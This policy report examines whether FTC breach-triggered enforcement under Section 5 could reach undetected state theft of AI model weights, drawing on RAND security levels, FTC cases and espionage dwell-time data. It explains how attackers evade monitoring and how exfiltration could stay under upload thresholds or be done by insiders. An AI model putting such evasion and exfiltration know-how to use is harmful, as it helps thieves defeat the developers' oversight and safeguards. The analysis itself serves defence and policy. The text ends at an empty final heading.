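# Breach-triggered FTC enforcement and undetected state theft of AI model weights

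## The FTC's security powers and what model-weight theft is

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US consumer-protection and competition agency. It polices corporate data security mostly through Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. It usually opens a security case after a disclosed breach, a complaint, a press report or a whistleblower reveals a security failure. Breach-triggered enforcement is enforcement that begins only after such a failure becomes known.

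Breach-triggered FTC enforcement developed around stolen customer records. AI developers also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A state attacker (a government's hacking or spying service, or a group working for one) might copy a leading model's weights without anyone else ever learning of it. Whether breach-triggered enforcement can address such a theft depends on what the FTC can do to a company and on how stealing weights differs from stealing customer records.

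### Section 5's two tests

According to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers, a company deceives if something it says, leaves out or does would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning roughly that it would matter to the consumer's choice. In a security case, the agency compares a company's public promises with its actual practice. Suppose an AI developer told customers that its defences could keep out foreign intelligence services, while its own engineers knew that they could not. That promise could be deceptive from the day the company made it, even if nobody ever broke in. A company that promises little, or openly admits a gap, gives the FTC little basis for a deception claim.

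An unfairness claim concerns a company's conduct and does not depend on a promise. A practice is unfair under the statute if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. Weight theft fits the consumer-injury requirement awkwardly because it first harms the developer, whereas the theft of card numbers puts cardholders at risk directly. Consumers suffer from weight theft only later and indirectly, if somebody turns the model against them or against a service they rely on. The FTC would have to argue that this later harm is likely and substantial, and that whatever customers gain from lighter security, such as faster product improvements, does not outweigh it.

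Neither test requires a completed theft. The phrase "likely to cause" covers injury that has not happened yet, and a false promise is false before any intrusion. The FTC therefore depends on breaches because of how it finds cases, not because Section 5 requires them.

### From investigation to consent order

An FTC investigation generally begins out of public view. In consumer-protection matters, the agency compels information through a civil investigative demand. Like a subpoena, the demand can require documents and testimony, but it can also require the recipient to write reports and answer questions. A company can petition to limit or quash the demand, and the full Commission rules on the petition. If the company still refuses to comply, the Commission must ask a federal district court to enforce the demand.

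The Commission may bring a case once it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law or has broken it. It issues a complaint setting out the charges, which the company then contests or settles. If the company contests them, FTC staff prosecute the case before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission, and a company that loses there can appeal to a federal court of appeals.

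A company that settles signs a consent agreement. It need not admit liability, but it accepts a final order and gives up its right to judicial review. The Commission puts the proposed order on the public record for comment, normally for 30 days, and then decides whether to make it final. In data-security cases, the resulting consent order usually lasts 20 years and typically requires the company to run a written security programme and have an outside firm assess it periodically.

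### What a violation costs

A first violation of Section 5 normally brings no civil penalty. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *What Can You Buy for $51,744?* (the title refers to an earlier year's maximum penalty) that the FTC normally cannot get penalties for unfair or deceptive conduct as such, but can seek them when a company breaks an FTC rule or a consent order. One rationale is that "unfair" is a broad word, and an order tells a company exactly what it must do before it risks a penalty.

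For years the FTC got around this limit by using Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to seek an injunction directly in federal court. Courts used to let it recover money for consumers in the same suit. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such monetary relief. The ruling ended consumer redress under that section, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*.

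The FTC can still seek redress under Section 19, but the process is slower. It must first win a final administrative order and wait for all judicial review to end. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is hard to show when a network was merely poorly defended. Redress also compensates consumers for injury, and the developer's customers may have no measurable loss after a theft of weights.

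A first offender can owe penalties in two situations. The first is when it knowingly breaks a trade regulation rule, which the FTC can write only after showing reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent" and holding hearings with some cross-examination. The second is when the Commission has already found the same practice unfair or deceptive in a litigated proceeding against someone else, and the new offender had actual knowledge of that finding. Another company's settlement does not count, and most data-security cases settle.

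A company that breaks an order, however, faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the federal regulation on eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. That maximum took effect in January 2025. Agencies normally raise such amounts every year for inflation, but there was no adjustment for 2026. A Federal Register (2026) notice from another agency, the Federal Maritime Commission, cites White House budget guidance to keep the 2025 levels. If a company continuously fails to obey an order, each day counts as a separate offence, as Mondaq notes. A single lapse that lasted a year could therefore cost up to about $19.4 million.

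So a developer that is not already under an FTC order ordinarily has to be caught twice before it pays a penalty, first in the case that leads to the order and then for violating that order.

### What a thief takes

A model's weights are the enormous set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. To answer a user, the developer's servers load the weights and calculate with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by the research institute RAND on protecting research know-how, contrasts that know-how with weights. Know-how is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some of it can leak through a glimpse of a screen. Weights form a single digital artifact, so a developer can put defenses around them, but a thief who gets through those defenses takes the whole set.

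Exfiltration, the copying of data out of a network without permission, leaves the original in place, so the developer's service keeps running and its users see no change. Any evidence would be in the logs of the developer's own machines and networks, provided those logs recorded the right events and the intruder did not tamper with them.

The thief gains the model's abilities without paying to train it, and also escapes the developer's supervision. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes in its report on openly available weights that use and misuse are harder to monitor for models with open weights than for models people can reach only through a web page or a programming interface. The same is true of stolen weights. Many safeguards are separate from the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several that the company,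 which makes the Claude models, runs itself: classifiers (separate models that read inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous content), later review of traffic, and vetting of customers who want exemptions. A thief who copies the weights gets none of these. The model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is copied with the weights, but whoever holds them can retrain the model to drop it.

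Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how much depends on those outer layers. The two models have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5, a marked advance in offensive hacking ability, is open only to invited users. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5, the public product, would also have Mythos 5.

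Distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs, is a cheaper way to acquire some of that model's abilities than stealing its weights. Developers are trying to prevent distillation, and according to rud.is, Anthropic believes this makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive. The weights have also become more valuable. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A state that had the right model might be able to repeat those discoveries.

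### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides the usual scale for rating defences against weight theft. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" and pairs each class with a security level. A developer is at a given level if its defences would probably stop attackers of the matching class.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
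|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking services, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

The study identifies 38 distinct ways to get at weights and estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive co-authored the study. The routes include physical access as well as hacking, so good network security alone does not earn a high level. The benchmarks for the levels are preliminary, and a rating is a judgement about likely outcomes rather than certification that a system has passed a test.

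For state theft, the important distinction is between SL3 and SL4. A developer at SL3 can expect to keep out organised criminals but still lose its weights to a competent intelligence service on a routine operation. SL5 is more demanding still. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to set out requirements for that level, describes the attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

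### Where leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters carried the story but said it could not independently verify it.

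Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise score, because an assessor without such access may miss good controls, though they may just as easily miss weaknesses. The objection is relevant to whether Anthropic has fully reached SL3, the level for criminals and insiders, but it is not a claim that the company could keep out a capable state.

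Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, has an appendix on weight security. According to rud.is's summary, the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use new chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's makers, exploited one after another). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, is secure against such attackers. It had already described these protections as security against non-state attackers when it introduced them in May 2025 under its own AI Safety Level 3 standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3.

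The appendix lists ten controls, including a cap on how fast data can leave the network, which slows the copying of very large files, and a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted the caveats in the public version, without indicating which six controls they apply to. Withholding them is sensible, since a list of weak points would help an attacker, but outsiders, including an FTC lawyer with only the public version, cannot tell which controls have known limits.

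Because Anthropic has said publicly that state attackers are out of scope, the FTC would find it difficult to bring a deception case against the company on that point and would have to rely on unfairness instead.

Better protection is possible, but the measures Rosen lists could slow the development of models. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that they include isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. In October 2026 Anthropic recorded on its safety roadmap that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, which is still some way from working like that every day. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

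If the FTC uses its usual breach-triggered enforcement to require developers to protect model weights, five things have to happen, each depending on the one before. First, a state attacker breaks in and copies the weights. Second, somebody notices. Third, somebody who knows about the theft reports it to the government or the public. Fourth, the FTC investigates and finds a violation of Section 5. Fifth, the developer is penalized, though a developer with no earlier order first receives an order and pays money only if it later breaks that order. The FTC controls only the last two steps.

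## What leads the FTC to open a security investigation

The usual triggers for an FTC investigation of a company are news reports, complaints from consumers or other companies, requests from Congress or other government agencies, and the FTC's own initiative. Mark Eichorn of the FTC listed them in *If the FTC comes to call* (2015), a post for companies that the blogger Dissent reprinted on DataBreaches.net.

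Everything on that list except the agency's own initiative requires someone outside the FTC to know or suspect that something is wrong. If a state attacker copied a developer's weights and nobody noticed, reporters and customers would have nothing to pass on. A request from another agency is the most plausible exception. An American intelligence service might find the stolen weights on a foreign government's network before the developer knew of the theft, but it would have to decide whether alerting a consumer-protection agency was worth the risk of revealing how it knew. FTC staff can also choose a target themselves, and the agency has brought some cases without a breach, but staff with no reason to suspect a particular company have thousands to choose from.

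### How an inquiry proceeds

FTC staff usually begin informally. They read public information and may contact the company, and some inquiries end there. If what they learn worries them, they may open a full investigation, often with a civil investigative demand, which gives the company 14 days to respond, according to JD Supra.

Staff may ask for audits and risk assessments, the written security plan, employee handbooks, training materials, and any security promises the company has made to consumers. They may interview employees who know the company's security practices, and they also gather information from experts, consumers, vendors and banks. At an AI developer, staff could presumably ask for internal assessments of how well the company protects its weights, including caveats like those Anthropic redacted from its public risk report. A formal investigation could therefore give the FTC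 far more information than outsiders have, but staff need a reason to open one.

FTC staff then compare the company's promises with its practice and judge whether the practice was reasonable. Reasonableness depends on how much consumer information the company holds, how sensitive that information is, the size and complexity of the business, and what better tools would cost. After a breach, staff also ask what happened, what protections were in place, how the company responded, and what harm consumers suffered or will probably suffer. If they think the company broke the law, they recommend a case to the Commission or try to negotiate a settlement. Otherwise they close the investigation, usually without the public learning of it.

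In the blog post that Dissent reprinted, Eichorn wrote that when FTC staff ask about harm after a breach, they focus on the consumer information entrusted to the company, "not its IP portfolio, trade secrets". Model weights are a clear example of a trade secret. The post does not bind the Commission, and the FTC could still argue that a stolen model is likely to injure consumers, but that would be an unusual case for the agency to bring. A more typical case would be one where the intruder had also taken users' conversations or account details, but a spy who came for the weights might not take those.

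Eichorn also said that staff would probably take a more favourable view of a company that had reported a breach to law enforcement and cooperated with the criminal investigation. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, noted that the FTC did not explain what counts as cooperation, or whether a company would lose credit for withholding privileged forensic reports. A company can earn this credit only if it has discovered the intrusion.

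### Why most investigations close

In 2016 Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, said that the agency closed about 70% of the data-security investigations it opened, usually because staff had found the company's security reasonable or good. She said the agency did not formally investigate every breach, because that would mean hundreds of cases a year (Threatpost, *FTC Closes 70 Percent of Data Breach Investigations, Weighing PCI-DSS Standard*).

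By then the FTC had brought and settled almost 60 data-security cases. If the 70% rate had held since the first of them, in the early 2000s, the agency would have opened roughly 200 formal investigations, or about 14 a year. This estimate is rough because Ohlhausen may have been referring only to recent years, but even 28 a year would be few compared with the hundreds of breaches she mentioned.

A high closure rate could mean that staff investigate widely and often find decent security, as Ohlhausen suggested, or that they lack the time to pursue doubtful cases. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the FTC identifies the companies whose investigations it closes only when it issues a public closing letter.

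When the FTC introduced *Stick with Security*, a series of advice for businesses, it gave more detail on why it may not pursue a case. A press report may turn out to be misleading, for instance because it omitted that the stolen data was encrypted. The company may be small and its data not very sensitive, or another agency may be better placed to act. Staff may also decide that a risk is theoretical. The FTC's example is a flaw in a mobile device that an attacker could exploit only with "highly sophisticated tools" and the phone in hand.

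The FTC has said it is more likely to pass on a case when exploiting the weakness would take highly sophisticated tools. That is sensible for ordinary consumer products, because few criminals would go to such trouble. It is a poor guide for AI developers, because the attackers most likely to want their weights include some who have those tools. If a researcher told the FTC that only a leading intelligence service could exploit a weakness at a developer, staff who applied the guidance mechanically might set the warning aside, although the guidance does not require them to.

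### The cases that went forward

In 2024, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published DFRLab's *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*, a survey of the FTC's security cases. Isabella Wright and Maia Hamin began with 306 consumer-protection cases tagged "privacy and security" in the FTC's online library. They kept those that involved a flaw in an information system or an outsider's break-in and that the FTC had brought under Section 5 alone. That left 47 cases from 2002 to 2024, about two a year.

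Wright and Hamin left out cases that the FTC brought partly or wholly under other laws, such as the children's online privacy law. They also left out insider threats, physical theft and careless disposal of records. Insiders and physical access matter for the theft of weights, so the 47 cases are little help in predicting how the FTC would treat a developer whose employee stole a copy.

Most of the failures were mundane. The FTC faulted companies in 20 complaints for storing consumer information unencrypted, and in 17 for not addressing commonly known or foreseeable weaknesses. Nine companies had not protected themselves against SQL injection, an old attack that involves typing database commands into a website's input fields. Fourteen complaints concerned poor monitoring or control of network access. In four of those, the FTC objected that the company did not watch for attempts to move data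 out of its network. The same kind of monitoring might help an AI developer catch someone copying its model weights.

The FTC typically argued that a company should have known better by pointing to public warnings from security experts, earlier attacks of the same kind, cheap or free fixes, or the FTC's own previous complaints. The same argument would work well against an AI developer that lost its weights through a guessable password or an unpatched server. It is much weaker where the attacker used a zero-day, because nobody had warned of that flaw and no patch existed. The FTC could still object to other weaknesses, such as missing logs or employees with more access than they needed, but it would first have to find out how the attacker got in.

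Wright and Hamin did not count what triggered the FTC's investigations, and any such count would be incomplete. The FTC's complaints describe what a company did wrong but seldom explain how its staff learned of it. If a complaint describes a breach, the breach probably led to the investigation, though a consumer's complaint or a letter from Congress may have come in between. Closed investigations leave even less of a public record. The claim that the FTC usually acts after a failure becomes known therefore rests on the agency's own descriptions and the pattern of its published cases.

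### Two breaches: TJX and Illuminate

TJX, a discount retailer, announced in January 2007 that intruders had taken customers' payment-card data, and the FTC's complaint followed in 2008. According to DFRLab, the agency faulted TJX for storing and sending information unencrypted, using weak administrative passwords, lacking firewalls, controlling wireless access loosely and running out-of-date antivirus software. TJX settled, as almost every company does. The hotel group Wyndham, which the FTC also accused of poor network security, contested the case, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's authority to police security under Section 5.

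Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, is a recent example. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.*, the FTC alleged that an intruder entered the company's cloud systems on 27 December 2021 with the credentials of an employee who had left in April 2018. Over 13 days the intruder reset passwords, deleted database resources and copied 787 database backups, which held personal information on more than 10.1 million students.

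None of the intruder's activity set off Illuminate's threat-detection system. The company noticed on 8 January 2022 only because several of its websites had gone down, which the FTC attributed to the intruder. The intruder then threatened to publish the data unless Illuminate paid a ransom, and the company eventually paid. If the intruder had copied the backups without deleting anything or demanding money, as a spy would have good reason to do, Illuminate might have noticed much later or not at all.

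The FTC did not say in its complaint against Illuminate what started the investigation, but it had strong evidence of negligence. In January 2020 an outside firm gave Illuminate a "C" for security and listed major weaknesses. A year later, it found that some remained. Some of the people affected waited a long time to hear about the breach. In October 2023 Illuminate identified nearly 387,000 more current and former students whose data the intruder had reached.

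The FTC also moved slowly. It announced a proposed settlement on 1 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach*, 2025) and made the order final on 5 June 2026 (EPIC, *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026), almost four and a half years after the breach. The order requires Illuminate to run a security programme, delete data it does not need, and tell the FTC whenever it reports a breach of consumers' information to another government body.

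Four years is a long time for students whose records have been stolen, but the order can still reduce the risk to data Illuminate holds in the future. An AI developer under a similar order would also protect its later models better. The order would do nothing about the weights already taken, and if models keep improving at their current rate, the developer might have replaced that model several times before the case ended.

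### A bad tip: LabMD

The FTC's case against LabMD, a laboratory that tested for cancer, began with information from a security company, much of which turned out to be false. *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018), a federal appeals court opinion, sets out the history. In 2005 somebody installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager had marked a whole folder for sharing, and from July 2007 to May 2008 that folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people.

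Tiversa, a data-security company, downloaded the file in February 2008. Months later it offered to sell LabMD its help and falsely claimed to have seen other people searching for the file and downloading it. Such claims were part of Tiversa's usual sales pitch. LabMD removed LimeWire from the computer and turned down the offer.

The FTC had been in touch with Tiversa since 2007, when both testified at a congressional hearing on file sharing, and it sought Tiversa's findings about companies' security. Tiversa was discussing a possible sale of its business and did not want to receive a formal demand in its own name, so it created an entity called The Privacy Institute. The FTC sent its demand to that entity in 2009 and received LabMD's file.

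The FTC issued its complaint against LabMD in August 2013. In May 2015, Richard Wallace, a former Tiversa employee, testified before the agency's administrative law judge. According to ZwillGen (2015), he said that Tiversa had reported LabMD to the FTC in retaliation for the refused sale. He also said that Tiversa's chief executive had told him to alter the company's records so that the file appeared to have been found at four internet addresses, including some belonging to known identity thieves. The National Law Review reports that FTC staff then said they would not rely on certain evidence from Tiversa.

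*FTC v. LabMD* (2015), a commentary on DataBreaches.net, faults the agency for not independently checking Tiversa's testimony and for continuing the case after a whistleblower had discredited it. Judge D. Michael Chappell dismissed the case that November. According to the FTC, he gave Tiversa's evidence no weight and found that the agency had shown at best a "possibility" of harm, although the statute requires that harm be likely. He also rejected the argument that everyone with data on LabMD's network was likely to be injured just because the network was at risk of a future breach.

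The full Commission reversed the administrative law judge in July 2016, holding that disclosing the file was itself a harm to privacy and that leaving it exposed was likely to cause substantial injury. LabMD appealed, and in 2018 the appeals court threw out the FTC's order because it did not tell the company to stop any specific practice. The court did not decide whether the exposure counted as substantial injury. By then LabMD had closed its laboratory, and ten years had passed since Tiversa downloaded the file.

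LabMD had exposed the file and Tiversa had downloaded it, but the evidence that anyone else had taken a copy was false. A tip about model weights could easily have the same gap. A security firm might find a vulnerability in a developer's defences, or even obtain part of the weights through it, without knowing whether a foreign government had already exploited it. The FTC could check the developer's logs, but it could not compel a foreign intelligence service to testify. It would also have to ask whether the firm was hoping to sell the remedy, a question it apparently did not ask hard enough about Tiversa.

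### Why thefts of consumer data come to light

Despite its delays, breach-triggered enforcement suits consumer data fairly well, because thieves usually have to do something visible to profit from it. Someone who steals payment cards uses them or sells them to others who will, and strange charges then appear on people's statements. Cardholders call their banks, and a bank that sees fraud on many cards can look for a shop where all of those customers had paid. Other personal records may surface when a seller advertises them online or a fraudster applies for credit in a victim's name. Extortionists, like the one who attacked Illuminate, contact the company themselves.

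A theft of customer data also has many victims, and only a few of them need to notice it. Breach-notification laws can oblige the company to tell the rest. Complaints to the FTC go into Consumer Sentinel, a database that more than 2,000 law-enforcement agencies can use, according to the FTC. So even a company with poor monitoring may learn of a theft from its customers or their banks, and so may the FTC.

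The theft of model weights may produce none of this. A government can run or study the model on its own computers, without selling it or contacting the developer. The developer's customers have no strange charges to dispute. If the government later used the model to attack other companies' networks, those companies might notice the attack, but they would struggle to tell which model had helped with it, and even more to tell whether that model was stolen.

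### Should regulators wait for breaches?

American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog think waiting for breaches is a mistake even for consumer data. In their book *Breached!* (2022), they call data-security law "too reactionary". They argue that it does too little to prevent breaches, focuses on the organisations that suffer them while ignoring others who contributed, and does too little afterwards to limit the harm. In an extract that Solove posted online, they complain of the law's "unhealthy obsession with data breaches". Hartzog made the same argument in *Unifying Data Privacy and Security*, which he submitted to Vermont legislators in February 2026.

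Solove argues on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that regulators wait for a breach and then achieve little by punishing it, because a penalty adds only marginally to the harm the company has already suffered. If he is right, the criticism applies with more force to stolen weights. A developer that never discovers the theft faces neither a penalty nor the angry customers and lawsuits that follow a known breach.

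There is a reasonable case for waiting for a breach, though. The FTC division that handles privacy has only a few dozen staff, according to DFRLab, and they must supervise 20-year orders as well as bring new cases. In a speech on the FTC website, Ohlhausen argued that the agency best uses its limited resources by concentrating on practices that are harming consumers or are likely to. A breach directs staff to a company where something is known to have gone wrong. It also gives them a date, a list of people affected and often a record of how the intruder got in, so they have less need to rely on hypothetical harm, an argument that failed before Judge Chappell. The FTC now also has a political reason to be cautious with AI companies. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the FTC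 to review investigations begun under the previous administration so that they do not "unduly burden AI innovation".

Investigating after a breach is at least workable for consumer data, because the worst failures tend to become public and a small agency can pick the most instructive ones. With model weights, the FTC would be choosing from a list of known breaches that might omit the most serious thefts, because the attackers best able to steal a model are also the best at hiding the theft.

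## Whether a developer would notice a state intrusion

A company may discover an intruder itself, or somebody outside may tell it. To discover one itself, it needs logs, which record who signed in, what they opened and where they sent data. Software can compare those logs with normal behaviour and raise an alert when, for example, an engineer's account downloads far more files than ever before. Many companies also install a monitoring program on each laptop and server to look for common hacking tools and techniques. Some restrict the traffic leaving their networks, so that a large unexplained upload fails or attracts attention.

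State attackers know these defences and choose methods that avoid them. An intruder who signs in with an employee's real password leaves log entries that look like the employee's. Routers, firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network often cannot run the monitoring program. Mandiant, a Google business that companies hire to investigate breaches, sees many such cases. In *M-Trends 2026*, its head of consulting, Kutscher (2026), recommends alerts based on unusual behaviour because attackers now change their servers and malware too quickly for lists of known ones to be enough. Kutscher also warns that the standard 90-day retention period for logs is too short for the most patient intruders.

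A security firm investigating one victim may tip off others after finding a server that the same intruder is using against them. The FBI or an intelligence agency may do the same after finding stolen files in the attacker's possession. Extortionists, like Illuminate's, contact the victim themselves.

### How long intruders stay

The newest figures are in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the firm's investigations during 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and its discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days.

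In 52% of all the investigations, the company found the first evidence itself. Someone outside told it in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%, for example with a ransom note. A spy who wants to keep using a stolen model will not alert the company, and without the attacker-notified cases, outsiders account for about 40% of the discoveries (34 out of 86). External tips also tend to come late. According to a summary of the figures on longform.social, intruders had been inside for a median of 25 days when outsiders gave notice and nine days when the company found the intrusion itself.

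Some espionage campaigns have lasted far longer than 122 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how suspected Chinese hackers used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that let them return to a network at will, against American law firms, technology companies, software providers and outsourcing firms. The hackers had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average.

The hackers put the backdoor on equipment that could not run monitoring programs. They were especially interested in VMware vCenter, software for managing virtual machines (simulated computers that can share one physical machine). In at least two cases they used vCenter to clone important servers, such as those that store passwords or control logins. An intruder can copy files from a clone without switching it on, so security software inside it never runs. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the hackers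 created a clone and deleted it in under half an hour.

In several BRICKSTORM cases, the hackers also signed in to the victim's internal code stores with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole collections of code as ZIP files. Someone stealing model weights might do much the same, although the download would be far larger. Sometimes investigators found the backdoor only in old backups, because it was already gone from the victim's machines. In many cases they could not tell how the hackers got in, because the logs from that time had expired. The FTC would have the same difficulty if it investigated a developer a year after a theft.

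Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, has stayed even longer. In February 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and other US agencies reported signs that the group had kept its access to some American networks for at least five years (*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). It used valid accounts and the administrative tools already on its victims' machines, so it had little need for malware that might set off an alert. It also deleted selected log entries and, in some cases, may have avoided using stolen credentials outside normal working hours, when a login would have looked odd.

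Volt Typhoon is an imperfect comparison for weight theft. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water systems in a crisis, and that its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. It did very little once inside, which made it easier to miss than an intruder copying an enormous file. Some of its victims were also small organisations with limited security, and a leading AI developer should detect intrusions better than they did. But five years is a long time to go undetected, and other state intrusions, including those at SolarWinds, Starwood and Microsoft's email service, went unnoticed for weeks or years at organisations with far more money.

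### The intrusions missing from the figures

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. They include no dwell times for intruders who are still hidden or who left unnoticed, so they make detection look better than it is.

Suppose that state attackers break into 100 companies, and that 40 of the intrusions never come to light:

| Number of intrusions | Days until discovery |
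|---|---|
| 35 | 10 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 5 | 400 |
| 40 | Never |

An investigator who knew only about the 60 discovered intrusions would report a median dwell time of 10 days, but the median across all 100 is 120 days. The average for all 100 can't be calculated, because 40 of them have no discovery date. If companies themselves discovered 52% of the 60 intrusions, as in Mandiant's investigations, that would be about 31 companies, or 31% of all the victims.

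The figure of 40 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The investigator's statistics would be the same if 4 or 400 intrusions had stayed hidden. The intruders who escape notice are also likely to be the most skilled and careful, so figures for discovered espionage are a particularly poor guide to what the best state hackers can do.

This also makes trends hard to interpret. The median could rise because attackers are hiding better, or because defenders have started to find old intrusions they had been missing. Mandiant attributes the rise in 2025 largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs. If companies found more of those cases because they looked harder, the longer dwell time partly reflects better detection.

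The BRICKSTORM campaign gives some idea of how much can remain hidden. After Google's first warning, CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reported that the attacks went back at least three years and had affected dozens of organisations, counting only what investigators had found in four months. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported that Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years.

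None of this shows that anybody has stolen a leading model's weights. Some hidden intruders never reach anything valuable, and an AI developer may watch its weights much more closely than the rest of its network. But the lack of a publicly known theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because outsiders probably wouldn't learn of a successful one.

### Copying a terabyte

An AI developer's most valuable file is very large, which gives the developer one advantage over a law firm. A model with 500 billion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits a second, an ordinary home broadband speed, would take about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 93 days.

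A thief can make the file smaller by storing each number less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the size to a quarter, at some cost in quality. The thief would have to do this on the developer's own machines, which creates more activity for somebody to notice, but it saves a great deal of time:

| Speed of the connection | One terabyte | A quarter of a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 6 hours |
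| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 2 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 0.25 megabits a second | 370 days | 93 days |

If a developer limits outgoing traffic, as Anthropic does, a thief who tries to exceed the limit fails or sets off an alert. Staying below the limit means keeping a connection open for weeks or months, and on any of those days an engineer might restart the machine, change a password or ask why a server is sending data to an unfamiliar address.

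The limit is more useful if the developer also tracks the total amount of data sent. Suppose an alert is raised whenever a machine has sent more than 50 gigabytes to a new destination. At 1 megabit a second, the thief would reach that total in less than five days, with only 5% of a terabyte copied. The thief could try to stay under the threshold by splitting the data among many destinations. The BRICKSTORM hackers already used a different set of internet addresses for each victim, and ran some of their control servers on ordinary commercial cloud services, where the traffic looks less suspicious.

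A limit on the company's total traffic would do little. A typical written chatbot answer is a few kilobytes, so a terabyte is roughly 300 million answers, which a very popular service might send in a day or two. The developer has to limit traffic from the particular machines that hold the weights, on every route out of them. It also has to allow exceptions so that it can move weights between data centres, and an intruder may be able to use those exceptions too.

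If nobody monitors the traffic, even a strict upload limit only slows the theft. At 1 megabit a second, copying a terabyte takes 93 days, less than the 122 days for which the typical discovered spy stays hidden. At a quarter of that speed, it takes 370 days, still less than the BRICKSTORM average. These comparisons somewhat understate the developer's chance of catching the thief, who also needs time to find the weights, and a steady upload is easier to detect than a silent backdoor.

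### Insiders and physical copies

A network limit does not stop someone who copies the weights onto a drive and walks out. A one-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket, and a fast one can write a gigabyte a second, so copying a terabyte would take about 17 minutes. The developer can make this difficult by disabling the ports on its machines, searching people at the door of the data centre and requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. These measures have to work during the theft, because if they fail there is no slow upload for the developer to notice.

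AI companies are taking the insider threat seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there, that it expected more of them, and that foreign governments might pressure employees after they joined.

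The North Korean IT workers are a useful comparison because they are intruders whom the victim hires, pays and gives work to. Even so, their median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations was also 122 days. Most of those employers were presumably less careful than a leading AI developer, but an insider with the right kind of access needs only a few minutes to copy a model.

### Whether a stolen model would give itself away

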